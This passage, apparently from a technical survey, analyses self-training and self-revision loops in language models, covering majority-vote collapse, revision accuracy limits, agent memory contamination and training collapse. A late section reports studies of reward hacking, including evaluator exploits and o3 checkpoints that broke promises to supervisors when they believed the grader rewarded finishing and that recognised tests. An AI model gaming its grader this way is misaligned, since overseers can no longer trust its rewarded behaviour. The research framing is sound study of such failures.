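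GRPO makes it difficult for a model to recover from a wrong majority answer once most answers agree. If 9 answers in a group of 16 match the majority, those 9 each get an advantage of +0.88 and the other 7 each get −1.13. If 15 match, the advantages are +0.26 and −3.87, so a lone right answer is heavily penalized. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this penalty grows without limit as the majority's share approaches 100%.

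A wrong majority on one question does not explain why all the others should end up with the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. In his model of yes-or-no questions, each question has its own parameter, and all of them share one more, which could represent a general preference for a certain answer. With three votes per question, the average push towards the leading answer is proportional to

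F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is that answer's share. F is zero at p = 0.5, the same unstable point as in the three-vote map. Each question's own parameter gets only a small part of the training signal when there are many questions, so the model takes longer to make up its mind about each one. The shared parameter gets a signal from all of them at once, so a small accidental bias has more time to grow.

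Above a critical number of questions, the bias wins and every question ends with the same answer. That number is roughly

N = ln(1/δ)/(λ²·ln[F_max/F])

where δ is the size of the accidental bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, F is the push at the starting value of p, and F_max is its maximum, reached at p = 0.79. Confident models are safer. Other things being equal, a model with a 70–30 split on each question can train on about five times as many questions as one with a 60–40 split. If the split is more uneven than 79–21, Ding's simple model predicts no collapse with any number of questions.

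This would explain why He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 questions but saw models exploit the reward with 512 or more. Ding also tested the idea on a small transformer. Collapse disappeared when he removed the shared direction and returned when he put it back. But forecasts based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time, so the formula is not yet a usable safety test. A small question set does not guarantee success either, as the AIME25 run shows.

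Another remedy is to take the labels from a fixed, earlier copy of the model, so that a wrong answer cannot win more votes by becoming more common. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this made training much more stable and gave about the same performance. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a fixed copy reproduced far less of the correct update than fresh labels did, even though they were nearly as accurate. A developer may have to accept slower learning in exchange for stability.

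### Is there a minimum level of ability?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026) suggests that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% before it can learn from its own judgements. The researchers used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Each model wrote eight solutions per puzzle, judged each one 16 times, and trained to prefer the solutions that it had mostly judged correct. For comparison, the same models also trained with judgements based on the true solutions:

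| Model | Starting accuracy | After training on own judgements | After training on correct judgements | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |

Model names give the number of parameters in billions. The Gemma results come from the best of four settings for how often the judgements had to agree. With the other three, the 1B model ended below its starting accuracy, so its small gain may be luck. When the 12B model could also revise its solutions, it reached 52.8%, nearly the same accuracy as with correct judgements.

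The last column shows a jump somewhere between 17% and 31%, but four models and one type of puzzle are too few to locate a threshold. The Qwen model also improved despite starting well below 30%. A high starting accuracy did not guarantee a large gain. The 4B model started at 75.8% on MATH-500, and training on its own judgements of other mathematics and science problems added only 1.6 points.

The model's ability to judge solutions may be a better explanation than its ability to solve puzzles. On 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 4B model accepted 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.10. The 1B model accepted 32% and 30%, a J of 0.02. After one round of training, J rose to 0.44 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 1B model. This fits the rule that a loop needs a positive J, but the samples are too small to show clearly that either starting value differs from zero or that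 the two differ from each other.

The paper notes that other researchers have improved models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters using the models' own feedback, so any minimum probably depends on the task and the model family. The 4B model passed the supposed minimum but learned to solve hardly any new puzzles. Three rounds of training raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

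## When does repeated self-revision lower accuracy?

A model can also revise its own answers without any training. Each round of revision fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. The better the first drafts are, the more right answers there are to spoil, so revision is most likely to hurt a model that is already accurate.

### Two rates and a limit

Let a be the share of answers that are right. A revision fixes a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability g, so accuracy afterwards is

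a_next = (1 − g)a + c(1 − a)

If both rates stay the same from round to round, the only fixed point is

a* = c/(c + g)

The error rate follows Orgel's linear map, with g as the newly added error and 1 − c − g as the feedback. In practice the feedback is between 0 and 1, so accuracy approaches a* from any starting point. A revision therefore raises accuracy only if accuracy is below a*.

Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy, and each revision corrects 30% of its wrong answers (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (g = 0.05). Repeated revision moves accuracy toward a limit of c/(c + g) = 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, the first revision corrects 30 and spoils 45, which lowers accuracy to 88.5%. The second lowers it to about 87.5%. With the same rates, a model that starts at 60% rises to 69% and then to about 75%, toward the same limit.

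Revision helps if g is below c(1 − a)/a, which is 0.033 in the 90% example. A better model needs a lower spoiling rate:

| First-draft accuracy | Break-even spoiling rate if revision fixes 30% of wrong answers | Break-even spoiling rate if it fixes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 100% |
| 75% | 10% | 33% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 11% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies this accounting to an experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after one self-revision. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, or 4% to 9% of the original 191. Even if it had fixed all nine errors, making more than 4.7% of the right answers wrong would have lowered the score.

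Better models may also fix a smaller share of their errors, because they don't make the easy mistakes. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on the harder problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94% of the time, fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and fixed 29.1%. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

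### Measured rates

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers to yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The last column applies the formula to some of Zhang's counts:

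| Model and task | First-draft accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
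| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 | 91% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it started with few right answers.

Part of that gain may come from formatting. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if a program cannot read it, so a revision that only makes a correct answer readable counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that such effects account for most of the apparent gains and losses from self-correction in small and mid-sized models.

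Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models, including commercial ones, on mathematics and multi-step yes-or-no questions. Four, including GPT-5, became less accurate. Of the other three, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. Those three changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The break-even rate depends on a and c, so 0.5% is not a universal threshold. It is roughly what the formula gives for a model that is right 95% of the time and fixes a tenth of its errors.

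Instructions affect how often revision turns a correct answer into a wrong one. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, this rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. They think real gains require models to fix wrong answers more often, which probably takes training. Zhang compared five instructions across 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. Pressing a model to change its answer spoiled more additional answers than it fixed.

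The rates also depend on the model's input. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading solutions by another model, Mistral. It fixed 40% of its wrong answers but spoiled 27% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 80% and spoiled 6%, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In another experiment, Llama revised 357 of its own working Python programs and broke 28. It broke 100 when it also received material written by Mistral.

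### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, estimated both rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across a range of models and tasks. For Llama3-8B, the rates stayed nearly constant, and accuracy converged on the same value whether the researchers set the starting accuracy to 0%, 100% or something in between.

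Their procedure makes constant rates more likely, because the model sees only its latest answer and so faces the same task every round. Even then, the average fixing rate can fall. Suppose half of the wrong answers are slips that a revision fixes 50% of the time, and the other half are misconceptions that it fixes 2% of the time. The average fixing rate is 26% in the first round, 18% in the second and 12% in the third, because misconceptions make up a growing share of the remaining wrong answers.

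In several experiments, the first revision brought most of the benefit. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised up to five times but gained almost nothing after the first pass. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent improvement in reasoning models, with diminishing returns in longer chains. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-8B did best after two rounds and slightly worse after three. If the rates c and g are constant, accuracy cannot rise and then fall unless c + g is above 1, so either the rates changed or the small drop was due to chance.

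Later rounds of revision can leave most earlier corrections intact. *BiVerify* (2026) tracked 288 initially wrong answers that its checking method corrected at some point, and 261 of them were still right at the end.

Rates measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. When Reitich changed the mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems, predictions from the overall rates missed the new accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with less than 1 point for the original mix. Reitich also chained two different operations and predicted their combined effect from each operation's rates. The predictions were fairly close on average, but in the worst group of problems one probability was off by 13 points.

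### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form and let them revise up to five times. With open-ended answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell. The models changed many answers, and later changes increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With multiple choice, accuracy rose slowly and steadily, and the models rarely changed an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

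High values of c and g would explain the fast early movement in open-ended answers, and low values would explain the slow movement in multiple-choice answers. The later decline suggests that the rates also changed, possibly because these models saw all their earlier answers, so each revision started from a longer and more confusing record.

The answer format also affects how to interpret a fixing rate. A model that detects that its answer to a four-choice question is wrong can fix a third of such answers by guessing among the other three options. On a yes-or-no question, every change either fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one. A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore change its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it changes its right ones to improve its accuracy.

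### Keeping only some revisions

A loop can raise its limit by keeping the old draft unless an evaluator accepts the revision. The fixing rate then becomes c·TPR and the spoiling rate g·FPR. With the AI judge from the MATH-500 example (TPR 0.838, FPR 0.336), the limit in the 90% example rises from 0.857 to 0.937, so revision now helps.

This only works if the judge is equally reliable on revised answers, and models are often poor judges of their own work. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that, of 86 competition problems, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% but picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

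*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) combines several error checks with rules for stopping and for returning to an earlier draft. On 440 reasoning problems, GPT-4 scored 58.4% without revision, 61.2% when only told to reconsider and 79.8% with the full method. Removing the option to return to an earlier draft lowered the score to 77.1%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method.

Another option is to choose which answers to revise. In Zhang's tests, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers that a trained classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising everything brought it to 83.7%.

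### When an agent reads its own notes

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can repeat its mistakes when it saves a conclusion to memory, later retrieves it as evidence and saves a new conclusion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, using a memory that never deletes anything. In the main experiments, the memory began with ten records about one fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the fact and added its answer to the memory.

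The copy function, γ(φ), is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved records is false. The researchers compare copying with a threshold of 1/k, where k is the number of records retrieved (eight in this case).

The value 1/k is easiest to understand when false records are rare. If a small share f of the memory is false, the agent retrieves a false record in about kf of its steps. If it copies that record with probability γ, about kfγ of the new records are false. The falsehood spreads if this share is larger than f, which means kγ > 1, or γ > 1/k. Eigen's condition for a rare master sequence to spread, Qs > 1, has the same form.

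Whether measured copying was above or below 1/k matched the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs on real facts and in 39 of 40 on invented ones. This is strong evidence that copying drives the outcome, but it is not a forecast, because copying was measured during the runs themselves. Copy functions measured on three invented topics, when applied to 44 new ones, underestimated the share of runs that ended mostly false by 27 percentage points on average.

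Most runs ended with a memory that was almost entirely true or almost entirely false. For example, two runs of Gemma 3 27B each began by retrieving eight records, seven of them false. In one run, the model still answered correctly, went on to write the truth in 148 of 150 steps, and ended with 7% of its memory false. In the other, it copied the falsehood, repeated it in 146 steps, and ended with 99% of its memory false.

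The runs split because the agent copies more readily when it retrieves more false records, so each false record makes the next one more likely. In a control simulation, Chen and colleagues replaced the agent with a biased coin flip that did not depend on the memory. With one setting of the bias, 113 of 300 runs (38%) finished in a middle range, compared with only 3.6% of the 220 runs with real models. The average is therefore misleading, because it described the outcome of only 8.2% of runs.

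Larger models were not immune. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs.

True records helped most when they came early. Chen and colleagues made 15 of the 150 new records true and varied only their timing. The memory ended mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came first, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. These figures come from only 15 runs each, but the schedules ranked the same in a test with 220 runs per schedule.

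Arithmetic explains much of why a small early correction can do more than a much larger late one. Adding 15 true records to a memory of 10 records cuts the share of false records by 60%, while adding them to a memory of 145 cuts it by 9%. A 60% cut at that later point would take about 218 true records.

Checking new notes against old ones can make a memory less accurate. When most of the memory was false at the start, a rule that admitted only answers that agreed with the majority rejected the corrections, which brought the false share to 99.3% for every model.

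These results apply to random retrieval. When a search system ranked the records by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by as much as 50 percentage points. The researchers make no claim about retraining. An agent reads only eight records at a time, so chance can affect whether a run ends mostly true or mostly false, whereas training averages over a whole dataset.

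### When revised answers become training data

A developer can discard a bad revision, but training on it changes the model that writes the next drafts. If the next model's first drafts are exactly as accurate as the revised answers it learned from, each round of training has the same effect on accuracy as one more revision. With c = 0.30 and g = 0.05, training on every revised answer would gradually lower a model's first-draft accuracy from 90% to 85.7%.

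Training can also change the two rates, which moves the limit. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) surveyed earlier work and found no general success from prompting models to criticise their own answers, but found that large-scale fine-tuning could make self-correction work. Training on revised solutions also helped the largest model in the earlier logic-puzzle experiment. But if training removes only the easy errors, c falls, which lowers the limit.

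Errors that the evaluator cannot detect are harder to remove. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a loop that started with an error rate of 43.7%, including 33.4 percentage points that its evaluator could not detect. Correcting the detectable errors also removed some of the undetectable ones, and the error rate approached 24.9%. When the loop reused wrongly accepted answers as training labels, the error rate was still 29.6% after eight rounds.

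## Why do loops that begin by improving later collapse?

A loop can start with a capable model and an accurate evaluator, improve for a while, and then get worse. Training changes the model's answers, so the conditions that made the first rounds work may not last. The answers can become less varied, the model can stop learning anything new from the training data, and it can learn to give wrong answers that the evaluator accepts.

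### A rise and fall on programming problems

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem, and a program received a reward only if it passed all the tests. Most runs used REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO and does not compare each answer with the rest of its group.

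In one run, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and fell to almost zero by step 200, although the kind of problem and the reward stayed the same. To see whether this was typical, Lin ran chains of ten training campaigns with up to 20 steps each. Every campaign continued from a model that the previous one had produced. The same pattern of a rise followed by a fall appeared within campaigns, across several seeds (separate runs with different random choices) and at both model sizes. These are the results for the 7B model at the end of the chain:

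| Training method | Seeds | Final pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% | 5% to 18% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14% to 28% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 16% to 25% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% | 0% to 28% |

Early stopping started each new campaign from the previous one's best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) and shortened it to about three steps more than the previous one had taken to peak. With five seeds per method, the 3B model ended at 4.9% with REINFORCE and 8.2% with early stopping.

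Within a campaign, the average pass rate fell about 17 points with both methods, from a peak of 34% to 17% with REINFORCE and from 37% to 20% with GRPO. GRPO ended higher because its models lost less from one campaign to the next. Adding early stopping to GRPO raised the final score by 3 to 4 points in two of the three chains. The third chain did well for nine campaigns, then fell from 35% to zero in the last one.

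A KL penalty did not help either. In chains of three 50-step campaigns, models with a penalty ended at 8% and 0%, compared with 22% without one. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each campaign to a model that the previous campaign had damaged.

### How much of the fall is real?

Lin's step-by-step scores are very noisy because each one comes from 16 programs for a single randomly chosen problem. A score of 81% means 13 of the 16 programs passed, perhaps because the problem was easy.

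Noise also exaggerates the fall from the peak, since the peak is the highest of up to 20 scores. If a model never changed and each of its 16 programs had a 20% chance of passing, the highest of 20 scores would average about 40%, and the model would seem to drop by 20 points. Some of the chain results, such as 11.28%, are impossible with 16 programs, so Lin probably averaged them over more programs, which would reduce the noise. Even so, chance could explain much of the 17-point drop.

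Lin also restarted training from three checkpoints of the long run. The new runs from steps 50 and 100 ended at 81% and 77%, and the one from step 150 ended at 0%. But their average scores over all 20 steps were 27%, 31% and 24%, so the runs differed mostly in their final scores.

The final results are better evidence. The untrained 7B model scored 25% in a single evaluation, so REINFORCE seems to have made it worse, and no method clearly improved it. Other tests complicate this conclusion. After five campaigns of REINFORCE, the models scored 12% on one set of Python problems and 42% on another, although an untrained 32B model scored similarly on both (38% and 34%). After ten campaigns, four of the final models averaged 9% on Python but 21% on C++, a language they had not practised.

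The experiments therefore show that this kind of training is unstable, and GRPO and early stopping probably limit the damage at 7B. It is still unclear how large or sudden the typical collapse is, because measuring that would require testing every checkpoint on the same problems. The experiments also do not establish the cause. Lin thinks the models narrowed onto a few brittle habits, but Lin did not track how varied their answers were during training.

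### Losing variety

Rewarding correct answers can raise accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. Suppose training makes a model more reliable on the easier half of its problems and less willing to try unusual approaches on the harder half:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, easier half | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a right answer, harder half | 10% | 1% |
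| Accuracy on one attempt | 35% | 45.5% |
| Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts | 78% | 54% |

This also limits what the model can learn next, because GRPO with an accurate evaluator gains nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. On the harder problems, the share of groups of eight with at least one right answer falls from 57% to 8%.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) named this pattern "self-improvement reversal", in which accuracy on one attempt rises while other abilities decline. They trained Mistral-7B and two Llama models for several rounds on answers they had checked against an answer key. Some models trained only on right answers, some on pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and some alternated between the two methods. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62% to as much as 73%, but gains generally flattened or reversed slightly after four or five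 rounds.

With all three methods, Mistral's answers became less varied in their wording, meaning and equations, whether they were right or wrong. Given up to 64 attempts per problem, the first version also found a right answer to nearly all the problems that later versions newly solved. This result is informative for mathematics and programming, but means little for multiple-choice questions, where 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option.

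Wu and colleagues also report that training favoured easy problems. They trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy rose when the model trained on pairs and fell with the other two methods. With all three methods, the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels grew relative to accuracy on the easiest level. But this relative gap can grow even when the model improves at both levels. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the relative gap grows from 75% to 80%. The result is therefore good evidence of uneven progress, but weaker evidence that the model got worse at hard problems.

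### When a loop has little left to teach

Less varied answers also make each round's training data more like the last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure of what a new round adds, which they call learnable information gain. They studied loops that generate their own questions and answers. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's text and then measure how well it predicts the text of the next round:

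C_t = cost of round t − cost of round t − 1

Here the cost is the average negative log-probability of a token according to the small model, which has learned only from round t − 1. If the new text is harder to predict than the old, C_t is positive. When the small model fits the old data perfectly,

C_t = KL(p_t‖p_(t−1)) + H(p_t) − H(p_(t−1))

where p_t is the distribution of the text in round t, KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and the entropy H measures variety.

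The gain can be zero even when the data has changed. Suppose the old round has four equally common kinds of solution, so each takes 2 bits to encode. If the new round contains only two of them, in equal numbers, each still takes 2 bits under the old encoding and the gain is zero. The distribution has moved by 1 bit, but its entropy has fallen by 1 bit, so the two changes cancel. Meaningless text would produce a positive gain, because the gain depends on how hard text is to predict and not on whether it is useful.

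In one experiment, Wang and colleagues ran a loop with Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, checking answers against the true ones. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked in round 4:

| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
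| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Performance also rose, levelled off and then declined with five other self-training methods. The basic loop showed the same pattern with a Llama model, and with Qwen on programming problems.

According to the paper, the decline begins when a model trains mainly on answers it already gives. Each round removes some of the less likely answers, so the model's range of answers keeps narrowing. This narrowing explains the loss of variety better than the loss of accuracy, because a model that narrowed onto right answers would become more accurate. To lose accuracy, it must narrow onto wrong answers or pick up new mistakes, and the measurements do not distinguish between the two. Some of the decline may be a change in answer format. The untrained model scored 68% on mathematics problems in the paper's main comparison, so the test behind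 the 43% peak was probably much stricter.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop cannot gain information about a skill beyond what the current model contains. The loop can still improve the model, since a majority vote can raise accuracy without outside information. The proof does not apply to the run in the table, where the true answers supplied outside information.

A loop can level off when the model has little left to learn. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. With a strict check on new programs and rewards based on the true output, progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, but accuracy did not collapse. In a similar run, fewer than 1% of the programs the model wrote late in training qualified for use. Running out of things to learn can therefore explain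 why a loop stops improving, but a lasting decline needs a further cause.

### An evaluator that gets worse without changing

One such cause is a fall in the evaluator's J during training. This can happen even if nobody changes the evaluator, because J depends on which wrong answers the model gives.

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer, an exploit. At first, 40% of the model's answers are right, 1% are exploits and 59% are ordinary mistakes. As in the earlier filter example, each new model reproduces the accepted answers exactly:

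| Round | Right answers | Exploits | J | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 1.0% | 0.79 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 2.3% | 0.67 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 2.9% | 0.23 | 88.9% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 3.3% | −0.05 | 90.2% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 17.1% | −0.10 | 91.7% |
| 40 | 37.2% | 62.8% | −0.10 | 96.3% |

The filter quickly removes ordinary mistakes, so exploits come to make up nearly all the remaining wrong answers. J then falls below zero and accuracy starts to decline, while the share of accepted answers keeps rising. Accuracy declines because the evaluator accepts exploits more often than right answers. If it accepted both equally often, accuracy would level off at about 98%.

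Exploits can spread faster if the model learns to work out what its evaluator rewards instead of finding one trick at a time. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this tendency in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the evaluator rewards.

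To measure this, they trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
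|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the models had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. In an experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, versions trained to exploit their tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

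These figures measure a tendency, not J itself, but a model with this tendency will give wrong answers if it predicts that the grader prefers them, which lowers J. High rewards do not reveal the problem, because a model that pursues the intended goal earns the same reward whenever the grader is right. Auditing J on a few carefully graded tasks may also miss it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified such a conflict as a test and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that.

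### The optimiser or the feedback?

A loop can collapse because of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model, even if all the rewards are correct. It can also collapse because of false feedback, which a better optimiser may only exploit more efficiently. A developer needs to know the cause because smaller or different updates may fix the first problem, while the second requires a better evaluator.

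Pu and colleagues separated some of these causes by changing the reward and the check on new problems independently. In some runs, the model earned a reward for predicting a program's true output. In others, the reward for an answer was the share of 16 attempts that agreed with it. The check, when switched on, admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one result:

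| Check on new problems | Reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 14% | 53% |
| On | true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement | 67% | 60% to 63% |
| Off | true output | under 1% | 50% to 58% |
| Off | agreement | under 1% | 18% to 38% |

In the simple language, runs without the check stayed near the starting accuracy when the reward came from the true output, but fell well below it when the reward came from agreement. The optimiser was the same, so false feedback explains the difference. The dynamics of optimisation, to which Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse, did serious harm in their comparison only when the reward was wrong.

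In Python, even rewards based on the true output failed without the check. The model began to write programs whose output depended on random ordering or other unstable details, so grading answers against the recorded output, an otherwise reliable method, became unreliable.

In another set of runs with the agreement reward, the check let through a fixed share of invalid programs. Accuracy was 67% with no leak and 65% with a 20% leak, but only 0.4% with a 40% leak, where the check's J was still 0.6. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. However, this J is for the check on problems, and the J of the reward for answers could have been much lower. The invalid share of admitted programs can also be higher than the leak rate. If nine in ten new programs are invalid, a 40% leak means that 78% of the admitted programs are invalid.

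For a loop that is already collapsing, three measurements would help to identify the cause:

| Measurement | If the optimiser is at fault | If the evaluator accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward as true accuracy falls | falls too | stays high or rises |
| J on the model's latest answers | stays well above zero | falls, often below zero |
| New run from the best checkpoint with correct rewards | collapses again | holds steady or improves |

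Loss of variety cannot distinguish the two because it occurs in both. The first measurement distinguishes Lin's collapse from the earlier case in which a small AI judge's reward kept rising while the model's true score fell. Lin's reward was the pass rate itself, and it fell, so wrong programs that passed the tests cannot explain the collapse. The tests could still have rejected good programs, for example because the model had started writing them in a different format. Reading a sample of the rejected programs would show whether this happened. The decline that Wang and colleagues saw with true answers also suggests that the cause is the updates or the shrinking variety of the data rather than false acceptances.

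### Which warnings came in time?

Learnable information gain gave the clearest early warning. In all six loops that Wang and colleagues tested, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. They compared several ways to choose a checkpoint:

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run all 15 rounds | 39.0% |
| Stop once the gain has stayed low for two rounds | 46.3% |
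| Stop when accuracy on held-out questions has not improved for two rounds, and keep the best checkpoint | 47.0% |
| Pick the best checkpoint in hindsight | 47.2% |

Held-out questions worked slightly better than the new measure, information gain, even though they gave no advance warning. A developer who saves every checkpoint can go back to the best one, so a late alarm wastes only a few rounds. Information gain doesn't require questions with known answers, but it can fail when the task changes. After a switch from mathematics to programming, its alarm came two rounds after the peak, until the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

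Four familiar signals gave no reliable warning in the basic loop: the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and two measures of repeated wording. The number of different correct solutions fell, but it had fallen only slightly by the time accuracy peaked.

Lin found no usable warning within campaigns, because on average 78% of each drop came in a single step. Noisy scores would produce the same pattern. When Lin simulated an early-stopping rule on recorded REINFORCE runs, the rule selected checkpoints that scored about 34%, but training with a similar rule ended at 22%. Some of the recorded peaks were probably lucky scores.

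In the Python runs of Pu and colleagues, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems was a useful warning sign. It rose from 0.16 to 0.44 when the check let through just 5% of invalid programs, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. But this compares separate runs in which the check let through different shares of invalid programs, so it does not show how many steps of warning a developer would get. Averaging over different kinds of test could hide the problem. When the check let through 40% of invalid programs, the model lost almost all its ability to predict outputs, yet its average across several tasks was 33%, slightly above its starting level of 31%.

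Strict checking early in training did not prevent a later drop in accuracy. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the check strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of invalid programs. The model kept pace with a fully strict run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% in the strict run. Letting through 5% from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point, so a single run is weak evidence of how many invalid programs a loop can safely accept.

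## Can ability and reliability both rise over many model generations?

Many of the loops in the previous section got worse within 15 rounds or a few hundred training steps. For each model to build a better successor, ability has to rise for much longer, and some ways of raising it also multiply mistakes. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to raise ability and reliability together. It works only if the model's failure rate starts low enough.

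### A step up in ability, then a vote

Christiano's procedure alternates between two steps. In the first, capability amplification, many copies of a model share the work on a problem that no single copy could solve, and the next model learns to match the group. Suppose the group's answer depends on ten decisions, and one bad decision ruins it. If each decision fails 1% of the time, the group fails about 10% of the time. After a second such step, the failure rate is 63%.

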